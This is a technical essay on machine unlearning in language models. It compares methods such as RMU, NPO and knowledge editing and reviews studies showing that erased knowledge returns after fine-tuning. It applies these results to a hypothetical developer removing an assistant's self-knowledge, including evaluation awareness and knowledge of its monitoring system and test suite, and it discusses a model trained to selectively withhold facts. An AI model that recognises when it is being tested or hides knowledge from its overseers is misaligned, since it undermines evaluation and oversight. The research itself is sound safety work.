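Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, and ignores its answers. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model reads the text $x$, and $M_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the same list from the original model. The vector $u$ is random but fixed, $c$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. The double bars with the 2 mean squared distance.

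RMU changes only a few layers of the model. It trains them to push activations on forget text towards the same meaningless vector, so later layers receive little usable information, while keeping activations on retain text where they were. It needs plain documents rather than questions and answers, which would suit self-knowledge because papers and news articles about a company's models could be used unedited.

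An RMU model typically produces nonsense near the erased topic. It answered the same virus question with "it is not the way it is added by someone". It can also lose the ability to use the fact when somebody supplies it. In an example from *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), an RMU model that had unlearned an invented author produced a string of meaningless letters even though the prompt stated the answer. If RMU were used to remove self-knowledge, this failure would cause problems for a business whose system prompt tells the assistant who it works for. It might help with Roger's worry that a model can read a removed fact in its context, but a model that breaks down whenever someone mentions its developer would not be very useful.

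### False answers and refusals

Training on false answers uses ordinary training with the answers swapped:

$$L_{\text{false}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}|x)\big]$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is a wrong answer to the prompt $x$. The loss can't fall below zero, so it doesn't drive the model towards collapse. The method needs a set of questions with invented answers, which someone has to write.

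Lizzo and Heck describe an early version by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich that needed no list of questions. Eldan and Russinovich trained a second model further on the text to be forgotten and compared its predictions with a baseline to find the words most closely tied to that text. They replaced these words with generic ones and fine-tuned the original model on the altered text.

A common variation trains the model to give a refusal, such as "I don't know", rather than a false answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of answers, training the model to prefer the refusal to the true answer. These methods let the developer choose what the model says instead, which gradient ascent and NPO don't. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models about the period before Britney Spears came under legal guardianship, which the models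 had been trained to forget. The NPO model invented a leaked sex tape. A model trained with NPO to forget its developer's name might similarly name another company.

The weakness is that the loss rewards a new answer but has no term for removing the old knowledge. Fan and colleagues had a second model judge whether the correct answer to a hazardous biology question followed from an unlearned model's free-form reply. The correct answer followed in 70% of cases for the original Llama 3, 2% after NPO, 16% after RMU, 24% after DPO with refusals, and 38% after ELM, which trains the model to answer as it would if prompted to play a novice. *Unlearners Can Lie* concludes that training a model to say "I don't know" only masks its knowledge. The paper does not run the same check on models trained to give false answers, but the form of the loss is identical, so I expect masking there too.

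### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing began as a way to correct single facts, such as the name of a president after an election. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for unlearning by making the new answer a refusal. The edited model should refuse to answer questions about the knowledge to be forgotten and answer all others as before.

Some editing methods treat part of the network as a memory. A layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers $k$, the key, by a weight matrix $W$, and the product $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. To store a new value $v^*$ under the key $k^*$, the smallest sufficient change is

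$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^*}$$

The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so $k^{*\top}k^*$ is the sum of the squares of the key's entries. Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $k^{*\top}k$, which is zero when the two keys are perpendicular and large when they are alike, so an edit also changes the outputs for similar subjects.

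ROME, the classic method, applies this principle with a more careful rule, and MEMIT makes many edits at once. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should leave other stored facts unchanged. GRACE and WISE store their edits in added memory, so the old fact presumably stays in the original weights.

Li, Wang and their co-authors had Llama 2 and Mistral unlearn 40 real-world facts. They scored each model by how much of the correct answer appeared in its reply. Before unlearning, Llama 2 scored 0.82 on the dataset and Mistral scored 0.86. A good method brings the score on the facts to be unlearned (the forget score) close to zero and keeps the score on the other facts (the retain score) high.

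| Method | Llama 2, forget | Llama 2, retain | Mistral, forget | Mistral, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

ROME ruined both models because the damage from its edits accumulates over a long list. AlphaEdit did best overall, but its advantage disappeared on facts that the models had learned by fine-tuning. On those facts, its retain score with Llama 2 was 0.25, compared with 0.69 for plain gradient ascent. This limitation matters for self-knowledge, which comes partly from pretraining and partly from fine-tuning.

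### Damage to general ability

Doshi and Stickland showed in 2024 that unlearning can damage a model's general abilities. They tested LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain text. After they used it to make Llama 3 unlearn hazardous biology, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 65.1% to 51.2%. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, fell from 8.07 to 5.17. RMU usually did less harm, but when Llama 3 had to forget all of biology, accuracy on the other MMLU subjects fell from 64.1% to 54.6% with RMU and to 60.7% with LLMU.

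More recent comparisons suggest that multiple-choice exams understate how much unlearning damages a model's other abilities. Fan and colleagues applied NPO and RMU separately to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the NPO model scored 72% and the RMU model 76%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written working, the RMU model scored 90% and the NPO model scored 0%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, RMU scored 45% and NPO 14%. DPO with refusals, tested on Llama 3, kept maths and instruction-following close to the original model's level, so the methods that forget most thoroughly are not the ones that best preserve other abilities.

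Peleg and colleagues tested what other knowledge a model loses during unlearning. They made a small Llama 3.2 forget the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked four kinds of question that it should still have been able to answer. The closest were about the shuttle Challenger itself, such as the year of its first flight. Others had the same form as the questions about the disaster but a different subject (how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres), or shared a word with them (the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench). The rest were general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of erased facts that the model still revealed under at least one wording.

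| Questions | Original | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the erased topic | 44 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Same form | 36 | 6 | 26 | 34 |
| Shared words | 70 | 42 | 58 | 56 |
| General knowledge | 86 | 64 | 85 | 84 |
| Erased facts still revealed | 100 | 16 | 96 | 100 |

NPO and RMU seem to do almost no harm on tests of general knowledge, but they destroyed most of what the model knew about the shuttle and failed to erase its knowledge of the disaster.

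Better data helped more than one might expect. Peleg and colleagues repeated the training with forget questions asked in both directions (from topic to fact and from fact to topic) and a retain set covering all four kinds of neighbour. The share of facts the model still revealed after NPO dropped from 96% to 12%, and gradient difference preserved nearly twice as much of the knowledge it was meant to keep. After RMU, the model still revealed every fact. All these models are small by current standards, and nobody has published similar figures for a frontier model.

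### A forget set for a model's developer and training

Pangolin is one of the chatbots that Berglund and colleagues invented. If it were a real assistant, and the company Latent wanted it to forget who developed it and how they trained it, the two sets, modeled on Peleg and colleagues' design, might begin like this.

| Set | Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Direct | Which company developed you? | Latent |
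| Forget | Reverse | Which assistant did Latent develop? | Pangolin |
| Forget | Indirect | Whose staff wrote the guidelines you follow? | Latent's |
| Forget | Direct | How did human ratings shape your answers? | Latent trained me towards answers that people preferred |
| Forget | Indirect | Why might you agree with a user who is wrong? | Raters may have preferred agreement |
| Retain | Close | How does RLHF work? | An explanation of the method |
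| Retain | Close | What did Latent announce this spring? | A cheaper version of Pangolin |
| Retain | Same form | Which company developed the iPhone? | Apple |
| Retain | Shared words | Where do pangolins live? | Africa and Asia |
| Retain | General | What is the capital of Peru? | Lima |

Peleg and colleagues expanded every question into 15 wordings and kept the indirect questions out of training to test whether the forgetting generalised. Latent would need to do the same, since Berglund and colleagues found that models learn descriptions best from many paraphrases.

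The iPhone, the animals and Peru cause no trouble. The two close questions do.

A model can use general knowledge of machine learning to infer the facts that Latent is meant to remove. If it can explain RLHF, and can tell from its own polite replies that it is an assistant, it can work out that people's ratings probably shaped it. Moving the RLHF question into the forget set would prevent this inference, but the model could then no longer help anyone with machine learning. Leaving similar material in both the forget and retain sets doesn't work either. If the same question and answer appear in both with equal weight, the two terms of gradient difference add up to $(1-\lambda)\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. At $\lambda = 1$ they cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. Below 1 it forgets the answer, and above 1 it learns the answer more firmly.

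News about the company raises a different problem because it is written in the third person. A model can learn who makes Pangolin from an article about Latent's cheaper version of it. If the forget set contains only questions addressed to "you", the model keeps that fact and, if it knows its own name, can infer who made it. If the forget set also covers the third-person question, the model can no longer tell a customer who makes a well-known product. The Challenger results suggest that unlearning would also spread to other facts about Latent, such as who runs it, though for Roger that would be a benefit.

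The model's taught identity is the hardest to separate, because it is present in every conversation, including any that Latent might put in the retain set. In knowledge editing, the key for "you" in "Which company developed you?" probably resembles the key for "you" in "Can you shorten this email?", so an edit to one would also affect the other. Refusing to name a maker would also be honest only if the model had really lost the fact.

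Cam Tice's narrower proposal would probably be easier to carry out, because few useful questions are closely related to the name of Latent's monitoring system or the contents of its private test suite. However, this judgement is based on unlearning results from history and biology.

### Before or after post-training

Latent would also have to decide when to unlearn. If it unlearned after pretraining, post-training could restore the same facts, since its dialogues teach the model its name, its maker and its nature. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, who built the Situational Awareness Dataset, found that chat models outperformed their base models on situational awareness but not on general knowledge, which suggests that post-training adds self-knowledge. The effect may be small for some models, since Llama 2 gained only a point on the dataset's short version.

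Latent could take its name out of the dialogues, but a similar edit would not be enough to remove evaluation awareness, which seems to grow during reinforcement learning even without documents about tests. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) discusses two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentions being evaluated roughly twice as often. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one reinforcement-learning run. These figures count what models write in their reasoning, so part of the rise could come from models becoming more willing to mention tests. Still, a developer who unlearned evaluation awareness before this phase would probably have to do it again afterwards.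 Later training on unrelated material can also bring erased answers back.

Unlearning last avoids this but can damage what the model learned in post-training. In *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, the original Llama refused 98% of harmful requests, while a version unlearned with IDK+AP refused none. IDK+AP trains the model to refuse questions from the forget set and to keep answering others normally. The NPO versions were too damaged to measure. The drop in MT-Bench scores that Doshi and Stickland found is the same kind of damage, because post-training teaches a model to hold a useful conversation.

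The choice of retain set probably contributes. Fan and colleagues, like Doshi and Stickland in their WMDP tests, used encyclopaedia text, which contains no instructions to follow or harmful requests to refuse, so the retain loss does not directly protect those abilities. Latent could add dialogues and refusals to its retain set, but the dialogues could not contain the identity it was trying to erase. Fan and colleagues also found that IDK+AP did less damage when they first trained the model briefly with DPO, and they suggest that DPO makes the transition to refusing smoother.

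## Recovery of unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning

Developers usually keep training a model after unlearning something from it, to teach it new tasks or fit it to new products, and customers may fine-tune it as well. Nobody seems to have tested whether unlearned self-knowledge would stay lost through this further training. In experiments on other facts, unlearned knowledge often returns during fine-tuning, sometimes within a few steps and on data that doesn't contain it. Researchers call this relearning when the knowledge returns faster or more fully than new learning would explain.

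Some researchers count how many training steps an unlearned model needs before it knows the erased facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that this count has no reliable baseline. Any model can learn a fact from training data that states it, so if the facts are back after 100 steps, nobody can tell whether the model still had them or learned them again.

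### Retraining on some of the erased facts

Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on T (RTT), randomly splits the erased facts into two parts, T and V. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and then asks it about V.

The facts used for fine-tuning and the facts tested afterward have to be independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help a model guess the others. For example, a model can't work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980 from the fact that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. If relearning the king's date also brings back Pac-Man's, then Pac-Man's must still have been in the weights, because fine-tuning on one date can undo whatever the unlearning did to hide both.

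They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and four sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each:

- Years asks when major events of the twentieth century happened.
- MMLU is the broad exam, regrouped into ten categories that share little information. Four categories served as T, one as V and the other five as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped is WMDP without its overlapping questions. A strict filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity.
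- Random Birthdays gives randomly generated names random years of birth. No model could have learned these in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to Llama by fine-tuning.

In each case T had 628 facts and V had 157. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on the wrong answer options. Deeb and Roger unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a method that blocks a fact in only one format hasn't removed it. They chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retained questions by at most 5%.

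To give the retraining the best chance of succeeding, they also ran six passes over T at each of six learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). They kept the rate and pass with the highest accuracy on V, and averaged over two choices of V. With so few questions, sampling error could still reach about 5.5 percentage points.

### The recovery rate

To express the result as one number, Deeb and Roger defined

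$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

The original model goes through RTT too, because practice with the question format can change any model's score.

If the original model gets 80% of V right after RTT and the unlearned model gets 72%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. This slightly overstates the unlearned model's knowledge, because a model that knows nothing still gets 25% by guessing among four options. Subtracting 25 from both scores gives 47/55, or about 85%. The correction matters more at low scores. A model that had lost every fact and scored 25% by guessing would still have an uncorrected recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. Deeb and Roger reported the uncorrected rate.

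### Facts learned in pretraining

Before retraining, RMU and gradient difference substantially lowered accuracy on the facts they were meant to remove, and training on false answers lowered it less. After RTT, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts that Llama had learned in pretraining, so the methods had hidden most of this knowledge and removed very little of it.

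Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they had to protect the model's other abilities. They made RMU progressively stronger on the Years questions. RTT still restored high accuracy on the erased dates, even when accuracy on retained questions had fallen to 25%, which is no better than guessing. It often did so even when they left out the retain loss altogether. RTT also restored most of the lost accuracy in a model that RMU's developers had unlearned and released.

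Suppose that Latent has unlearned everything Pangolin knew about itself, including its name, its maker, and the company's private test suite and monitoring system. The next round of post-training includes dialogues in which the assistant introduces itself as Pangolin, made by Latent. These dialogues would act as T. The name of the monitoring system would be part of V, since nobody could guess it from the company's name. If the result for dates and exam questions carries over, training on a few harmless facts about Pangolin could bring back most of the facts Latent cared about removing. Latent would do better to keep the assistant's name and maker out of the forget set, though this leaves the risk from related text discussed below.

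When the unlearning text was only related to the tested facts, RMU lowered accuracy more than gradient difference did. Gradient difference worked best when unlearning, retraining and testing all used the same multiple-choice format and the loss covered only the answers. RMU would probably be better at suppressing a model's answers about itself, because a developer has no complete list of what the model knows about itself. But RMU's suppression doesn't survive retraining.

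### Facts learned by fine-tuning

The birthdays are the exception, since RTT recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy after gradient difference or training on false answers, though the recovery rate was still high after RMU.

An earlier version of the paper reported that RTT recovered the birthdays too. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names were listed with more than one birthday. When they replaced the duplicates, the result reversed for two of the three methods.

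To find the score RTT gives when there is no knowledge to recover, they ran it on a Llama that had never learned the birthdays. Its best score was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate under 35% corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 35%, which is close to 31.2%. So these two methods may have removed most of the birthdays.

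Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then erase them will overstate how robustly unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger stress that they tried only one dataset of this kind.

The exception suggests that it might be possible to remove self-knowledge taught in post-training, such as an assistant's name and manner of describing itself. It doesn't suggest the same for what the model learned about AI companies from the web. These two kinds of knowledge overlap, because a product's maker is usually in the news, whereas the birthdays appeared only in the fine-tuning data.

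### A model built to hide its knowledge

A low recovery rate is informative only if RTT can recover facts that are still in the model. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to retain its facts after unlearning. They taught Llama a set of birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so the facts had to be stored in the first half, and stopped when accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays with gradient difference. This changed only the second half, so it could block access to the stored facts but not alter them.

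A harder version of the test used other people's birthdays as the retain set. The model had to learn whose birthdays to withhold, because it would have failed on the retain set if it had stopped answering all birthday questions. This took an extensive search for settings and several attempts. The best resulting model correctly answered 35% of questions about the erased birthdays and 82% of questions about the retained ones.

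RTT quickly brought accuracy on the erased birthdays back to 83%, about the level of the retained ones, without repeated attempts. So RTT can reveal facts that a model hides selectively, at least in an artificial case like this one. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result transfers to knowledge that a model hides more naturally. If it does, a Pangolin that had learned to withhold facts about its own tests while still answering questions about other companies' tests could stop withholding them just as quickly.

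### Related text that doesn't contain the answer

Deeb and Roger retrained on erased facts, but a developer's fine-tuning data may contain none of them. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked how closely the data must relate to the erased knowledge to bring it back. They considered an attacker who has the model's weights, or pays for access to a company's fine-tuning service, but has only limited or harmless data.

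In the first experiments, the attacker had part of the erased text. The researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, forget 200 questions and answers about ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then retrained it on some of those questions, leaving out every one that named a particular book by each author, and tested whether the model could produce the missing titles. One author had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When asked to complete the pair, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions that mentioned only the first book, it gave the correct second title.

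Researchers took a version of Llama 2 that had been trained on the Harry Potter novels and then made to unlearn them, and retrained it on excerpts from the books. They first deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the excerpts. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" afterward.

In both experiments, the missing name came back more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. More retraining didn't always help, and in the TOFU experiment success declined after about 40 steps. These tests are less strict than RTT, because an author's books or a novel's characters are more closely related to each other than the facts in RTT, such as one about a king and one about a video game. Hu and colleagues did check, though, that the missing names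 couldn't be inferred from the retraining text alone.

In later experiments the attacker used only public information. Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions, found online articles on each subject, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that answered none of the test questions. They used these paragraphs to retrain models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. In one example, a second model rated a model's answer 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards, and 8 again after retraining on two public articles. They also retrained a model on general descriptions of the main characters in a Harry Potter novel, with no text from the book, and recovered passages it had memorised from the novel.

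This is closer to the situation of a developer who wants to remove only a few sensitive facts, as Cam Tice proposes. Latent could keep its test suite and monitoring system out of all later training data, but it could hardly exclude general explanations of benchmarks and monitoring, because a model that helps with machine learning needs them. Those explanations relate to Latent's private tests roughly as public medical articles relate to the erased biology, so they might be enough to revive the details.

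### Text from another field, and arithmetic

Fine-tuning on one field can even restore unlearned knowledge of another. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a single run. They used a method related to RMU that adds a fixed vector to the model's activations on forget text. They then fine-tuned the model on five passages from one field and tested it on both. Three epochs on the five cybersecurity passages restored most of its accuracy in biology.

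In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an RMU version of Zephyr on the retain set, which contains only material that the developer wanted the model to keep. After one pass, the model regained most of its erased accuracy in cybersecurity.

The 2026 forum experiment that found Llama's refusals gone after IDK+AP also tested fine-tuning on data less related to the erased subject. The experimenter took six versions of Llama 3 that had unlearned hazardous biology by different methods and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Biology accuracy rose in all six. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy from these experiments, in per cent, where guessing gives 25.

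| Experiment | Fine-tuning data | Unlearning method | Tested on | Original | Unlearned | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | 5 erased biology passages | Relative of RMU | Biology | 63.9 | 26.8 | 59.0 |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 erased cybersecurity passages | Relative of RMU | Biology | 63.9 | 26.8 | 58.1 |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 erased biology passages | Relative of RMU | Cybersecurity | 43.3 | 25.3 | 33.6 |
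| Chen and colleagues | Retain set | RMU | Cybersecurity | 44.6 | 27.0 | 42.4 |
| Forum experiment | School maths | RMU | Biology | 73.2 | 28.1 | 69.5 |
| Forum experiment | School maths | NPO | Biology | 73.2 | 26.8 | 49.3 |
| Forum experiment | School maths | IDK+AP | Biology | 73.2 | 35.2 | 40.4 |

Fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored much more biology knowledge than fine-tuning on biology text restored cybersecurity knowledge. Training on one subject probably restores the other because a single unlearning run hides both in the same way. If a developer unlearned self-knowledge and weapons knowledge together, later training on one might restore the other, so separate runs might be safer.

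Dang and colleagues also tried versions that push activations towards a meaningful direction, such as the one associated with truthfulness or refusal, instead of a random one. Fine-tuning these versions on five cybersecurity passages recovered little, and their biology accuracy stayed between 28% and 34%. But deleting a single direction from the activations, without fine-tuning, returned biology accuracy to between 62% and 64%, almost the original level. A developer who ran only the small fine-tuning test would have wrongly concluded that these versions had lost the knowledge.

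The gains after arithmetic fine-tuning are imperfect evidence that unlearned knowledge returned. A version unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1% in biology, but its MMLU score also rose from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the fine-tuning may simply have restored the model's general abilities. The NPO version wrote incoherent text, so its higher multiple-choice score is weak evidence of recovery. When the experimenter restored knowledge with a different technique, only 40% to 47% of a sample of newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. A smaller check after the arithmetic training found a similar pattern.

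The RMU model's biology accuracy came back almost completely while its MMLU score fell slightly, from 62.5% to 59.2%, so a general recovery of the model's abilities can't explain the gain. If self-knowledge behaves the same way, leaving every mention of AI out of later training data would not be enough to keep it from returning, because training on mathematics could restore it.

### Retained questions, erased questions and both

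Chen and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of fine-tuning data, using TOFU's invented authors. They started with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had been trained on all the authors and then made to unlearn a tenth of them. They fine-tuned it for one pass on questions about the retained authors, the unlearned authors, or both.

Chen and colleagues measured how much knowledge returned by extraction strength, which is one minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If a model finishes a 20-token answer after seeing the first five tokens, its extraction strength is 0.75. The reference model in the table never trained on the erased authors. The last row shows their method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), which sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

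| Method | After unlearning | After retained questions | After erased questions | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| RMU | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| FRP | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Training on both sets gave the strongest recovery for every method. For the first four methods, the retained questions alone restored a good deal of the erased knowledge, even though they contain nothing about the erased authors. The effect was most striking for gradient ascent, which had reduced the model's usefulness score, a combination of nine measures of performance on material it should have kept, to zero. One pass over the retained questions raised that score to the reference model's level and also brought back part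 of the erased answers. A developer who tried to repair the damage from unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning could easily undo the unlearning as well.

These results also weaken the hope, raised by the birthday experiment, that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove. The model had learned about the invented authors only through fine-tuning, yet the answers erased with gradient difference partly returned. The two experiments do not settle the question, because they used different facts, tests and retraining data. Latent therefore could not assume that Pangolin's taught identity would stay removed.

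FRP resisted recovery best, but it made the model much less capable. The model's usefulness score was 0.41 after pruning, compared with 0.59 for the reference model. The same trade-off appeared when cybersecurity knowledge was removed from a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B. After a fine-tuning pass over the retain set, the pruned version stayed at 42% on cybersecurity, while the RMU version recovered to 55% (the original model scored 58%). But pruning had lowered the MMLU score from 79% to 67%.

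Chen and colleagues also proposed a score, the forget-retain alignment gap, to estimate how much an unlearned model will recover without having to fine-tune it. The score is high when unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter for the forget set. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the amount recovered was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The correlation for the total distance the weights had moved was only −0.36. The score mainly separates pruning from the other methods and is little help in predicting which of the others will recover less. Computing it takes less than half a minute on the small Llama, while the shortest fine-tuning test takes about 30 minutes, so a developer could use it to reject bad candidates early.

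### Why the experiments disagree

In a second series of tests, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on different RMU and NPO versions of the same small model, again with one pass and the same learning rate, and got very different results. After RMU, extraction strength was 0.04 when the model was fine-tuned on either the retained or the erased questions alone. Only fine-tuning on both together produced substantial recovery, to 0.46. Paraphrases of the erased questions left RMU at 0.04 and NPO at 0.08, and an equal mixture of erased and retained questions raised them only to 0.09 and 0.11.

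These results don't show that paraphrases are safe, because training on the erased questions themselves brought back almost nothing in the same series. The training was too light to revive the knowledge from any single source. Chen and colleagues say that robustness can't be judged from a setting in which no method recovers anything. Self-knowledge appears online in many wordings, but a paraphrase test of it would be meaningful only if training on the original wording had recovered the knowledge under the same conditions.

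The amount of training explains part of the difference. The erased questions are a tenth of the dataset, so one pass over them takes about 50 steps, while a pass over the full dataset takes about 500. The two runs therefore differ in both the kind of data and the length of training. Length isn't the whole explanation, because a pass over the retained questions alone is nearly as long as a pass over the full dataset, and it didn't restore the erased knowledge in this RMU version.

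More passes over both sets recovered more knowledge. RMU's score rose from 0.46 after one pass to 0.94 after five and almost 1 after ten. After ten passes, NPO reached 0.82 and FRP 0.75. The reference model's score also rose, to 0.37 after ten passes, because it was learning the answers for the first time. New learning can't explain the difference between 0.37 and the other scores. FRP's low scores after one pass thus largely reflected a delay in recovery.

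Learning rate mattered even more. The next table shows the RMU version's extraction strength and usefulness score after one pass over both sets. The usefulness score was 0.58 before the fine-tuning.

| Learning rate | Extraction strength | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 0.00001 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 0.00002 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

At the lowest learning rate, the model appears to have forgotten permanently. Doubling the rate brings back nearly half of each answer, on average. At the highest rate, the training damages the model so much that it can't produce the answers, which again looks like successful forgetting. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how much is recovered. At the highest rate, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from the RMU version, while Adagrad recovered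 0.60.

This is why Deeb and Roger searched over learning rates and kept the best result. It also explains how Dang and colleagues restored biology knowledge with only five passages and about 15 steps, since they used a rate of 0.0002, though rates aren't strictly comparable between different kinds of fine-tuning. The most successful recovery attempt is the relevant one for a safety claim, because a developer might happen to train at a rate that recovers nothing and later use one that does.

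The conflicting results on unrelated text are harder to explain. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 1,000 samples of text, including some from Wikipedia, and the Wikipedia text restored nothing, while the forum experiment restored almost everything with arithmetic. One possible reason is that Dang and colleagues had also used Wikipedia text as their retain set. The unlearning had already trained the model to keep its activations on such text unchanged, so fine-tuning on more of it may have changed the weights very little. This would not apply to school maths problems unless they resembled the retain set. Chen and colleagues' result seems to contradict this explanation, since they restored cybersecurity knowledge by fine-tuning on the retain set. But they may have used WMDP's own cybersecurity retain set, which consists of software repositories and has far more in common with the erased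 material than an encyclopaedia does. The experiments also used different models and unlearned versions, and none of them changed one factor at a time.

The measures differ too. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by slightly preferring the right option, while extraction strength requires it to reproduce the answer word for word. A model could therefore recover on multiple-choice questions and hardly at all on extraction strength. Multiple choice is probably the relevant measure for self-knowledge, because a model can behave differently in a test without reciting a description of it.

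### Continued training of a model without self-knowledge

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Developers now also train their models with long runs of reinforcement learning, and whether that revives unlearned facts is still an open question. It would be hard to answer for evaluation awareness, which can grow during reinforcement learning anyway. If an unlearned model started to recognise tests again, the developer couldn't tell whether old knowledge had returned or the model had worked out how to recognise them from the training tasks.

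The two cases are easier to separate for a specific fact, such as the name of a monitoring system. The model can't work out the name, so if it knows the name after a round of training that never mentioned it, the fact must have survived unlearning. Latent could keep some of the erased facts out of all later training data and ask the model about them after every round. Results vary so much with the data and the learning rate that facts could return after one round even if none returned after the round before.

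Latent has less control over its customers. A bank that fine-tunes Pangolin on bookkeeping problems has no reason to test the assistant's self-knowledge. If the arithmetic result carries over, the bank could restore that knowledge without noticing, since the assistant's bookkeeping would look the same. Latent would have to test each customer's version itself, which it can't do for models whose weights it has published.

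## Why recovery is easy, and methods built to resist it

Fine-tuning on a few erased facts, or even on school maths, can bring back other erased facts that aren't in the fine-tuning data. Some researchers think unlearning adds one mechanism that suppresses all the erased answers, so undoing it for a few facts undoes it for the rest. Others think unlearning mostly changes parts of the model that ordinary text also uses, and that later training restores those parts. The evidence comes from work on hazardous biology, historical dates and toy tasks, and nobody seems to have tested either explanation on self-knowledge.

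### One inhibitor for all the erased facts

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, call the suppressing mechanism an inhibitor. It blocks the answers to a certain kind of question but leaves the stored facts intact. When someone retrains the model on a few of those facts, the easiest way for training to restore the answers is to weaken the inhibitor. Since the same inhibitor blocks the other suppressed facts, they come back too.

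They demonstrated this with a classifier that had learned to pick out clusters of points from a uniform background. They made it unlearn two groups of clusters, A and B, and then retrained it on B alone. Its accuracy on A rose from 2% to 93%.

Language models show signs of something similar. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning. They hardly differ until the last third of the layers, which turn what the model has computed into an answer. Dang and colleagues' result also fits, since deleting a single direction from the activations restored nearly all of a model's erased biology knowledge.

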